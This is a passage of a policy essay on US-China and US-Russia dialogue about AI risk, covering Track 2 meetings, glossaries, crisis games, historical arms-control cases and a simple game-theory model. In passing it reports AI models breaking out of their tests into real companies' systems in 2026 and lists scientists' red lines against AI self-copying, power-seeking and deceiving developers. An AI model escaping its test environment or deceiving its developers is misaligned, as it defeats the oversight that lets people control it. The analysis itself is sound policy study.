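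This is a good argument, but Chu also said that Americans who cut themselves off could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She hopes Americans will gain from contact almost exactly what Blumenthal fears China will gain. A Chinese official who read her remarks would have reason to say as little as possible, and both delegations could end up listening to prepared statements.

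Some information helps both sides, however. If American officials learn that a Chinese company shuts down any model that breaks out of a test, China loses nothing, and the Americans have less reason to mistake the next breakout for an attack. Learning how to make the model more capable would help only the side that learned it. The case for talks is strong for the first kind of information and weak for the second. Blumenthal and Chu seem to disagree mainly about whether officials can separate the two.

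### Which disputes have stopped meetings

| Dispute | What happened to talks |
|---|---|
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | China cut three military channels and five other kinds of cooperation |
| Chinese balloon, February 2023 | Blinken postponed his visit, and China declined a call between defense chiefs |
| Arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | China put off nuclear arms control talks but agreed to the Lima statement in November |
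| Threat of sanctions over copied models, July 2026 | Bessent and He spoke on July 30 and went on preparing for the summit |
| Agencies' accusations of copying, September 8, 2026 | Officials discussed AI in New York on September 20 |
| New chip restrictions, November 16, 2026 | Trump and Xi met on November 19, but no separate AI exchange is known to have followed |

Disputes over Taiwan and military intrusions have closed channels of communication, but it is not clear that disputes over technology have closed any. The July call took place amid several disputes. TTNews' *U.S.-China call lays groundwork for upcoming Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) mentions import duties, rare earths, possible Chinese weapons for Iran and new Chinese AI models. He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about recent American measures, and the two sides agreed to communicate more.

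This pattern is encouraging for the AI dialogue, but the evidence from 2026 covers only a few months, when both presidents wanted to keep a trade truce. No crisis over Taiwan comparable to the one in 2022 has occurred in that time. If one did, military talks, including any about AI in weapons, would probably stop first. The trade channel and its discussion of civilian models might survive.

Limits on what officials can discuss can eventually end the talks altogether. Officials who cannot discuss chips, speak for the companies or describe their own warning systems may decide that another meeting is not worthwhile. Kulacki suspects that such disappointment helped to end the nuclear talks in 2024. It may also be why the Geneva delegations never met again, since no public quarrel ended that dialogue. If the AI exchange planned for November 2026 did not take place, the new chip restrictions are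 one possible reason, but it is at least as likely that the two sides had not prepared enough to discuss.

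## How can shared awareness come before a formal agreement?

Governments can prepare for an agreement long before they negotiate one. In the bottom-up approach, experts and working officials first develop a shared awareness of a danger, common terms and common practices, and leave commitments for later. For AI, starting with commitments looks mostly unworkable. No nuclear-armed state voted for the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, and the US-China dialogue has no mandate to negotiate limits. The theory of the bottom-up approach is well developed, but history only partly supports it.

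### Who has proposed it

SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that nuclear-armed states start by identifying which attributes of AI systems they find destabilizing, then consider how those risks could appear in each part of nuclear command and how to reduce them. Diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, worked through three scenarios for a similar purpose at a SIPRI workshop in Stockholm. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a project on military AI in general that also maps the risks before anyone works out measures against them.

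The European Leadership Network, a London-based group that includes many former officials, focuses more on who should be talking. Its *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* recommended in 2023 that Track 2 meetings address technical subjects, such as practical ways to assure human oversight. Gryazin argues in *Beyond the Rome Declaration* that sustained military dialogue builds familiarity before tensions rise. The network is also a partner in the Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* project, which aims to produce a list of specific options for AI in nuclear operations.

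*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel" for civilian models. Each country would reduce the risks of its own models for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange warnings and testing methods. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) adopts Sheehan's term and calls for regular meetings between technical specialists from government agencies. There is also Chinese support from Fudan University, which saw the value of the May summit more in shared understanding and continued dialogue than in any immediate breakthrough.

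Supporters disagree about where this should lead. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to produce modest constraints on both countries. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much to expect, and would discuss red lines only after a gradual process had restored some trust. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus, and admits that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. So some see the bottom-up approach as preparation for an agreement, while others see it largely as a substitute for one. Either way, it has to make each country's own systems safer, but to prepare for an agreement it also has to change what governments are willing to promise.

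### How a lesson could become a commitment

Suppose American and Chinese specialists discuss missile warning and notice that software trained on the same simulated attacks can make the same mistake with satellite data and radar data. Neither side has to trust the other to believe this, because each can test it on its own systems.

The specialists then need common terms. Su and colleagues report that in China "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for detecting threats, planning and making decisions. A promise about AI in "command and control" might therefore cover a radar network under the American definition but not under the Chinese one.

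Next, the specialists brief their own officials. This step is hard for outsiders to observe and probably the most fragile, because it takes someone who understands the problem and can also get a meeting with a general or a minister. The officials may not have a position yet. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American nonprofit, says the five recognized nuclear states may struggle to find common ground partly because each lacks internal clarity about AI. A briefing could help a government decide what it wants before it has to state its position to a rival.

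If the briefing succeeds, each military changes its own practice, perhaps by using separately developed software for its satellites and its radars. Each does this to avoid false alarms and benefits even if the other side does nothing. The two governments can then promise each other to continue, which requires little of them because both are already doing it.

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the United States and China each had their own reasons for keeping humans in control of nuclear use, and that they negotiated only the timing and context of the 2024 Lima statement. This is plausible, but it also shows a weakness of the approach, since a promise that requires no concessions may not change what either government does.

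Parts of this process may already be under way. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. Su and colleagues cite a December 2024 remark by the commander of Russia's nuclear missile forces, who said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because nobody had fully studied the technology. An American officer might well give the same reason, though "currently" leaves room for a change of mind.

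Meetings can fail without shared awareness. Singer thinks this happened in Geneva in 2024, when the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts. This account is a little too simple, because the Chinese delegation also included science and industry officials.

Sheehan thinks such exchanges can build what he calls confidence in the other side's understanding, but he does not expect them to produce trust in its intentions. A detailed conversation often shows whether Chinese officials have thought about a risk and built safeguards, even though Americans cannot take their word that they take it seriously. Knowing this is useful, although a government can understand a danger well and still decide to accept it.

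The exchange can also help a rival build better models. By Sheehan's rule of thumb, a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable is probably worth giving even to an adversary. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organize red teams, which try to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts those teams use to extract sensitive data.

### The theory of expert communities

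The political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of how experts influence relations between states. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem;
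- standards for judging whether a claim is true;
- a common policy project.

Such a network matters most when leaders are uncertain. Even a powerful government cannot easily tell where its interests lie if it does not understand the problem. Experts can explain the likely consequences of an action, which is different from guessing what a rival intends. Leaders ask for their advice and sometimes give them official posts. Haas argues that if the experts' ideas become part of an institution, cooperation can outlast the balance of power that first supported it.

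Haas also acknowledges that how far states follow the experts still depends heavily on the distribution of power. He cites John Ikenberry, who found in a study of postwar economic policy that experts could agree only in areas removed from the "political whirl". This is discouraging for AI, because presidents discuss it as a race to win.

Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, applies the theory to nuclear arms control. He argues that American specialists developed the main ideas, the US government adopted them as a basis for negotiation, and they then spread to the Soviet Union and into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. In his account, the community began in one country, so its members had to persuade their own government before they could influence a rival.

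They also disagreed among themselves on many points. Some thought conflict came from clashing national interests, and others thought weapons themselves were a serious cause of tension. Adler finds that they could still work together because they agreed on the short-term advantages of arms control. This part of the theory suits AI well. Specialists who disagree about whether AI will surpass humans could still agree on how to test a model's ability to help someone develop biological weapons.

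Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticizes research on these communities for focusing narrowly on scientists and on single cases. The focus on single cases is a serious problem because researchers tend to choose famous successes. A reader commenting on *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, an essay about one such success, makes the same objection. Measuring how often expert contact works would also require counting the meetings that led to nothing, which few people write about.

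### A game between two states

A simple game shows when shared awareness would be enough. Two states each decide whether to race for a dangerous technology or hold back. The payoffs here are invented: a state gets 4 points if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races.

Let p be the probability, as one state sees it, that the other will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The state restrains itself only if 4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3. Both states would do best if neither raced, but they may race anyway because each doubts that the other will restrain itself.

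Now suppose that experts in both countries discover that racing is more dangerous than anyone thought, which lowers each racer's payoff by 1. Racing alone is now worth 2, and racing together is worth 1. Restraint is better if 4p is greater than 1 + p, so the threshold for p falls to 1/3. A state that thought its rival equally likely to race or not would have raced before the discovery, but would now hold back without a formal agreement.

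The result is weaker if only one state learns this. That state would need less confidence in its rival, but the rival's threshold would still be 2/3, so the state would have little reason to expect more restraint from it. If each state knows that the other has also learned the lesson, each has a reason to raise its estimate of p. Contact helps with this because, although a state can study the danger alone, it cannot easily find out what its rival has understood.

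The discovery does not make restraint worthwhile if the payoff from racing alone is high enough. If that payoff starts at 5 instead of 3, p would have to be above 2 before the discovery, which is impossible. After the discovery, racing alone is worth 4 and p would have to be above 1, so even a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would gain nothing by restraining itself. Verification and penalties can change this. If inspectors catch half of the states that race alone, and each state caught loses 2, the average payoff from racing alone falls by 1 and the threshold for p becomes 1/2.

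| Situation | Racing alone | Both racing | Chance of the rival's restraint must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Original payoffs, after the lesson | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Racing alone is worth 5 | 5 | 2 | Impossible |
| Racing alone is worth 5, after the lesson | 4 | 1 | Impossible |
| The same, with inspections and penalties | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |

A more alarming lesson could also be enough. If racing reduced each racer's payoff by a further 2 instead of 1, restraint would be better at any p above zero, even with the higher payoff for racing alone. Whether awareness is enough therefore depends on how large the danger is compared with the advantage of racing alone.

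False alarms in missile warning probably resemble the first game, since neither country gains from the other's mistakes. The race to build the most capable models looks more like the version with the higher payoff, at least to an official who thinks falling behind is the biggest risk.

Awareness can also make matters worse if states learn that the technology is more useful than they thought. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too. Anthropic's Mythos may have shown officials in Beijing both why such models are dangerous and why China would want one.

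### Pugwash and the ABM Treaty

The Pugwash conferences, which began in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In the early 1960s they discussed anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming missiles. Many Soviet officials saw such a defense as harmless. American scientists argued that it would not stop a determined attacker and would lead both sides to build more missiles. Two of them, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on this at the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India.

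In *Arms Control Physics*, the physicist Frank von Hippel says that two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped to persuade their government. Both also belonged to a smaller US-Soviet study group. According to *Communicators in the Cold War*, scientists first suggested the group at a Pugwash conference in Moscow in 1960, and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led its American side from 1962 until it ended in 1975. The group was unusually well connected. A participant list at the National Security Archive includes Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant, who later helped to negotiate the ABM Treaty as President Nixon's national security adviser.

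But the Soviet government heard the proposal from an American official before the scientists met in Udaipur. A 2021 history from the Russian think tank PIR Center quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Over lunch on January 16, 1964, 11 days before the conference opened, William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, suggested to Dobrynin that both countries give up large missile defenses. The scientists may have made the idea more convincing, but they were not its only source.

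They also did not convince everyone quickly. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected American arguments against missile defenses when he met President Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey. Adler lists several other Soviet motives for the 1972 agreements, including fear of the American lead in technology, a wish to make nuclear parity official, and the money a treaty would save. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that states often use arms control talks to compete, and that historians have few Soviet documents to work with. The scientists probably helped Soviet officials understand why a defense could be dangerous, but there is little evidence that the treaty would have failed without them.

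The shared understanding did not last either. Adler thought it had proved more durable than the superpowers' disagreements about long-term goals, but the United States withdrew from the treaty ten years after he wrote. President George W. Bush wanted defenses against smaller nuclear powers and did not think they would upset the balance with Russia.

A later case raises the same problem of cause and effect. By early 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev had made nuclear cuts depend on limits to President Reagan's missile defense program, an example of linkage. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident who had just returned from seven years of internal exile, argued publicly that the program would never amount to much and that Gorbachev should go ahead with the cuts. Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and Nuclear Reductions* notes that the Soviet leadership endorsed this view two weeks later. Sakharov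 may have persuaded Gorbachev, but such a quick change could also mean that Gorbachev, who had allowed Sakharov to return, had nearly decided already.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe so that nobody could arm them without a code. That December John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly in the hope that Soviet officials would copy it. Soviet weapons later had comparable locks.

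The evidence that American openness led the Soviet Union to develop locks for its weapons is thin, mostly the order of events and what Americans hoped for. Soviet leaders had strong reasons to develop locks anyway. They worried about losing control of their weapons to their own officers, and for years they kept many warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Su and colleagues mention the locks as an example of past cooperation between nuclear states, but "cooperation" may be too strong a word for what was mainly one government explaining its own practice.

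The case is still attractive because the openness had so little downside. Explaining why a weapon needs a lock does not help anyone open the lock, and the lock protects the weapon's owner whatever a rival does. Sheehan's parallel approach has the same advantage. An American lab that found a better way to keep AI agents inside a test environment could publish the general method without waiting for a Chinese lab to offer something in return.

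### Rules written by navies

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and naval officers did much of the negotiating. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, crews could no longer simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and they had to signal their intentions when maneuvering close together. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to review what had gone wrong.

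American officers reported fewer dangerous incidents afterward. The yearly reviews continued through most of the tense early 1980s, which suggests both navies found them useful. Officers could discuss a particular near miss with people who knew how hard it is to turn a large ship, and this contact probably improved behavior at sea.

It is less clear that contact produced the agreement. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev wanted results for their Moscow summit, where the two countries signed the naval agreement the day before the ABM Treaty. The Soviet navy was also growing and had more ships to protect. Most of the regular contact came after the agreement. The case shows that working officers can write practical rules, but not that habits must come first.

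Su and colleagues suggest similar rules for military AI that would limit how forces behave rather than what they own. One of their examples is a planned American, British and Australian test of AI that analyzes sonar data to track Chinese submarines. The two sides might agree on how close an uncrewed vessel may come to a submarine, and each side's crews would notice if the other broke the rule.

### Laboratories after the Soviet collapse

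American and Soviet scientists met in 1988, when they measured each other's underground nuclear tests. In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union ended, the directors of the two main American nuclear weapons laboratories visited the closed cities where their Soviet counterparts had worked. Scientists from both countries then began joint physics experiments, and in 1994 they started working together to protect Russian plutonium and highly enriched uranium from theft.

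The two governments' separate program for the same purpose started earlier but moved slowly, largely because of disputes over access to Russian sites. The laboratories had new security equipment working at a Moscow institute before the end of 1994. This comparison is probably the best evidence in these cases that contact between professionals made a difference, because the same two countries tried both methods at about the same time.

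The comparison is imperfect because the laboratories started with some of the easier sites. Money also mattered, since Russia's nuclear cities were desperately poor and the United States was paying for the work. In 1996 the director of one Russian weapons laboratory killed himself after months of being unable to pay his staff. Chinese AI laboratories are not in that position, so American scientists could not count on the same welcome.

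Both governments also had to allow the visits. Russia ended most of the cooperation in late 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had ruined relations. By then some of the scientists had known each other for more than 20 years.

### The warning center that never opened

In September 1998 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share information about missile launches. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a more detailed agreement to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would watch warning data side by side.

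The United States and Russia never opened a permanent center for monitoring missile launches together, although conditions were favorable. A false alarm over a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 had shown both countries the danger of mistaking a launch for an attack. They had also tried joint monitoring around New Year 2000, when people feared that computers would misread the date, and Russian officers spent several weeks working with Americans at a base in Colorado. But the two governments could not agree on who would pay taxes on the American equipment or who would be liable for accidents, and they later quarreled over missile defense. Presidents revived the plan more than once without result.

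This is a serious failure for the bottom-up approach, because shared awareness and practical experience did not lead to a working institution. It also counts against the view that a decision by leaders is enough, since two Russian presidents and an American one had approved the plan. It still failed, apparently because nobody with enough authority cared enough to settle a dispute about taxes.

### Must leaders decide first?

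Many specialists think expert contact achieves little until leaders want an agreement. Experts consulted for Chatham House's *The US and Russia* estimated that new arms control would most likely emerge from a crisis, because both governments had so little political will. They still saw some value in expert dialogue as a way to understand doctrines and new technologies. Pugwash exists to bring experts together, but its *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) also concluded that better technical tools cannot resolve political disputes when states are unwilling to cooperate.

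The nuclear test ban is an example of shared understanding coming before a formal agreement. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and agreed in less than two months on a system for detecting nuclear tests. Their governments then argued about inspections for nearly five years. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators completed a treaty in ten days.

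But the negotiators could work so quickly partly because of what scientists had learned. Countries could detect distant tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so the treaty banned those. Small underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the treaty did not ban underground testing. Kennedy and Khrushchev decided to make an agreement, but what it could cover depended largely on the technical work.

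The current US-China dialogue also began with the two countries' leaders, but after much less preparation. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, a reporter asked Trump whether the AI risks under discussion were biological, nuclear or cyber. "Could be, yeah," he answered. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026), which quotes the exchange, concludes that nobody had yet defined the common problem and suspects the vagueness suited both governments. The vagueness made the dialogue easier to announce but left officials with little to discuss.

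American and Russian leaders and experts have done little to build shared awareness of AI's risks. Chatham House finds that Russia's expert community has moved away from arms control. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* argues that the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since New START expired. Specialists can still meet unofficially, but they have few officials to brief.

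In most of these cases, leaders first had to let the experts meet and later had to accept the experts' proposals. The experts could not control when leaders would make that second decision. If a serious AI accident frightened American and Chinese leaders into wanting an agreement within ten days, their negotiators would have to use whatever definitions and tests were already available.

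## What have unofficial dialogues on AI achieved?

Unofficial dialogues have produced definitions, draft rules and crisis scenarios that American and Chinese negotiators could use at short notice. It is much harder to tell whether the dialogues have changed what any government does. Participants often believe they have, and their best example is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but the public evidence that the dialogues influenced it is mostly its timing. American and Russian experts have together produced far less work on AI.

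### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds by June 2026, or about two a year. In the same period, the US and Chinese governments held one round of official talks on AI. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, two private organizations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded the dialogue. The participants, mostly former officials, retired officers and academics, have usually met in third countries, often in Munich.

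Early on, each team wrote memos for the other about how AI can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, explained why in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). If one side thinks the other does not understand these failures, it expects the other to rush unsafe systems into service and has a reason to cut corners too. The memos gave each team evidence that its counterparts understood these failures, but no evidence that either country's generals did.

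*Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) reports that the teams also used the first three rounds to discuss whether to keep AI-enabled weapons away from certain targets or whole areas. They considered agreeing not to corrupt the data used to train each other's weapons. Corrupting this data could easily backfire, because a weapon that has learned to mistake civilian targets for military ones might kill the attacker's own civilians. The Chinese team proposed five levels for grading weapons' autonomy.

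The two teams affirmed only that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that the dialogue should continue. They did not publish a list of forbidden targets. Five years later, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who by then led the American delegation, suggested that both countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. That would put one important target off-limits, but it was Kahl's own idea and not a joint position.

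### Two glossaries

The dialogue's best-known product is a pair of parallel glossaries, though people often describe it as a single shared glossary. American experts wrote one and Chinese experts wrote the other, so that each side could see what the other meant. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which first appeared on August 30, 2024, draws on US government documents where possible but has no official status.

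The entry on autonomous weapons shows why the comparison matters. The American glossary uses the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can override it. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, the Chinese government defined the weapons it wanted to ban much more narrowly, as those that operate without human intervention throughout and cannot be stopped once started. A drone that selects and attacks targets by itself but can be switched off could therefore meet the American definition and not the Chinese one. If the two governments agreed to ban "autonomous weapons" without agreeing on a definition, China could give up almost nothing under its own.

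Other entries would need more work before a negotiator could use them. The American glossary defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's people or immediately disable half of its infrastructure or livable environment. In the United States, 20% is nearly 70 million people, so an AI-assisted epidemic that killed 10 million Americans would fall below that threshold, though nobody would want an emergency channel to exclude it.

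Progress has been slow. At the dialogue's 12th round in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American glossary gained those nine in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, was encouraged that the five recognized nuclear states published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after about ten years of difficult discussions.

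The two sides had still not finalized a mutually agreed glossary, as Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) complained, but they had not set out to write one. A single definition might have been vague enough to hide their disagreement over autonomous weapons. Without one, though, officials who want to sign something must still choose between the two sides' definitions or write a third.

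### Essays and Edelman's account

Members of both delegations have also begun to answer each other in print. In November 2025 Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, proposed ways to decide which military AI accidents to address first. The usual method multiplies an event's probability by its harm, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. She suggested that governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or start with the systems closest to deployment. Sun Chenghao of CISS preferred to combine these methods, because a technology that looks immature may enter service suddenly. He also warned, more candidly than either government has in the official dialogue, that in many supposedly supervised systems humans only give formal approval and have little real chance to intervene.

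A second set of essays, from February 2026, covered AI risks from criminals and terrorists. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposed common safety guidelines so that a user refused by an American model could not turn to a less restrictive Chinese one, or the reverse. Qi Haotian, writing from the Chinese side, accepted most of this but wanted cooperation to grow in small steps and not restrict poorer countries' access to AI.

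In the summer of 2026, David Edelman made fairly modest claims for the dialogue. He told Hass that unofficial meetings explore ideas for policy rather than policies, and that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. He said officials rely on outsiders because they do not have time for 100 hours of discussion or for writing 50-page studies. He thought the dialogue might have better ideas than official talks, but did not claim that it had better access. Hass added that several meetings could pass without progress before a sudden improvement. Deniability makes frank discussion easier, but a government that can deny any connection with a dialogue is also unlikely to credit it publicly.

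### Draft rules and crisis exercises

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a mediation organization in Geneva, brought together Chinese, American and other experts for two years, and they drafted a code of conduct for military AI. HD's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* says the participants included former officials with military, intelligence and weapons-design backgrounds. They wanted to find out whether, setting aside their governments' public positions, they could agree on limits before AI weapons became too common to restrict. No government is known to have adopted the code.

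A related series of talks covered the testing of military AI. Its organizers are the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and INHR, a small group based in Geneva. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first headed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined the talks in about 2020. He told DefenseScoop that the two sides talked past each other until both wrote down their definitions (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024).

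In one exercise, an AI-enabled weapon from "Blue-Land" hit an aircraft from "Green-Land" and killed the pilot. The algorithm had made a mistake, and Blue-Land had to convince Green-Land of this. The players quickly realized that nobody would believe this explanation in a tense relationship. A former senior US official who took part called this an eye-opener for the Chinese, who had wanted to discuss general principles. A country could make its explanation credible only if it had tested the weapon properly beforehand and could describe the tests.

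The participants therefore spent nearly two years on model practices for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which CNAS (2024) published that December. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* recommends, for example, testing a system in conditions as close as possible to those it will operate in, and tracking where the data came from. A military could adopt most of these practices on its own. The participants also worked on standards for investigating accidents, so that the other country could trust that a weapon involved in one would not return to service until it was fixed.

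The discussions were sometimes uncomfortable. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, one Chinese participant suggested that 75% safety would be enough, and that one American might die as a result. The former US official thought the participant might have been joking.

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has its own crisis games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed many of them. They began as short hypothetical cases and grew into games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. She wrote the scenarios so that players could not tell which country had caused the accident. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and she learned a good deal from how their concerns differed. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that almost everyone had stressed keeping humans in the loop.

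However, neither series seems to have released a full account of what its players did, so outsiders know which lessons the participants drew but cannot check them. Payne's games between language models are much better documented than any game between American and Chinese experts.

The European counterpart has published slightly more. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes four meetings that CISS and HD held in 2024 and 2025. In one scenario, military software misidentified a civilian ship, and the agencies and countries involved had no standard way to contact each other. The participants recommended deliberately slowing AI-assisted decisions at critical stages. This is useful advice, but a navy that expected to be attacked first would find it hard to follow.

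### Scientists and companies

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are mainly for scientists. They began in Britain in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, organizes them. The best-known participants are the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Yao works at Tsinghua, and the other two work in Canada. At each meeting the scientists sign a short public statement.

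Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their developers about any of these abilities. Participants called for international arrangements for AI emergencies, including incident reporting, in Venice that September. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to require safety assurances from developers before deployment and to agree on red lines that others could verify.

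These statements are much more specific than anything the two governments have signed, largely because the signatories do not have to enforce them. When models broke out of their tests and into real companies' systems in 2026, nobody had a duty to act under the Beijing statement. The models may not even have crossed its line on cyberattacks, which covers only attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.

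The statements may have had some influence in China. Some of the Chinese signatories advise their government, and in September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting, a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework that mentioned the risk of future systems escaping human control. But the timing is weak evidence of influence, because the same concern was already widespread and appeared in the Bletchley Declaration, which China had signed.

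Companies have joined a few of these exchanges. In April 2025, researchers from Chinese universities, several countries' AI safety institutes, and American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic met at a conference in Singapore and agreed on a list of research priorities. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records a meeting in Beijing that October. The participants included people from industry, and they discussed semiconductors, which the American government kept out of the official talks a year later. Other exchanges are aimed at the public. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) cites a panel of American and Chinese computer scientists that Senator Bernie Sanders convened to warn about AI.

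Contact between government testing bodies is weaker. The United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 without China. China created a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025. The two countries' bodies are not known to hold regular exchanges.

Scientists can discuss a model's dangers without being able to examine it. One example is Anthropic's reported refusal, mentioned by Semafor, to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos. The resulting exchange is lopsided because American researchers can download many of the best Chinese models and test them freely, while Chinese researchers have to take Anthropic's description of Mythos largely on trust.

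### Where the Russians are

The older US-Russian forums have done little on AI. The Dartmouth Conference, which began in 1960, was for decades one of the main unofficial meetings between Americans and Soviet citizens, but it is not known to have published anything on AI. It has shown little public activity since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The PIR Center in Moscow once ran a joint master's degree with an American institute in California. It still works on nuclear arms control but is not known to have produced a recent joint American-Russian paper on AI. Pugwash has done more, including its 2026 workshop in Rome on AI and nuclear weapons.

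The European Leadership Network avoided this problem in 2023 by commissioning separate papers on how the nuclear powers, including Russia and China, think about AI in nuclear command. Such papers are useful when experts cannot easily meet, but the authors cannot question each other as they would in person.

Russians have taken part in at least one dialogue on military AI with Americans and Chinese. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* lists participants from 13 countries, including Russia. The dialogue has American, Chinese and international delegations, and the Russians belong to the international one. Russians and Americans may find it easiest to meet in a large group, because neither side has to explain why it is holding talks with the other.

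Meeting has also become riskier for Russians. Since 2015 Russian prosecutors have been able to ban foreign organizations as "undesirable", and Russians who take part in a banned organization's work can go to prison. In April 2022 the government closed the Carnegie Moscow Center, which had been one of the best places for Russian and American arms-control specialists to talk.

### From Track 2 to Lima

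Both of the dialogue's hosts often cite the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The public record offers partial evidence on whether the dialogue influenced that statement.

| Date | Event | Specific to nuclear use? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Fu and Allen report that both teams want human oversight of AI-enabled weapons | No |
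| March 2021 | A US national commission on AI urges Washington to affirm human control of nuclear use and seek the same from China and Russia | Yes |
| October 2022 | US nuclear policy promises to keep a human in the loop | Yes |
| April 2024 | Brookings reports that both teams agree humans must control the final decision | Yes |
| August 2024 | The two teams publish their first glossaries | No |
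| October 2024 | A US memorandum on AI repeats the human-control rule | Yes |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree in Lima | Yes |

The record supports one part of the participants' case, since American and Chinese experts publicly agreed on nearly the same principle seven months before their presidents did. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never made such a statement before the presidents met in Lima, so the Chinese experts took this position publicly before their government did.

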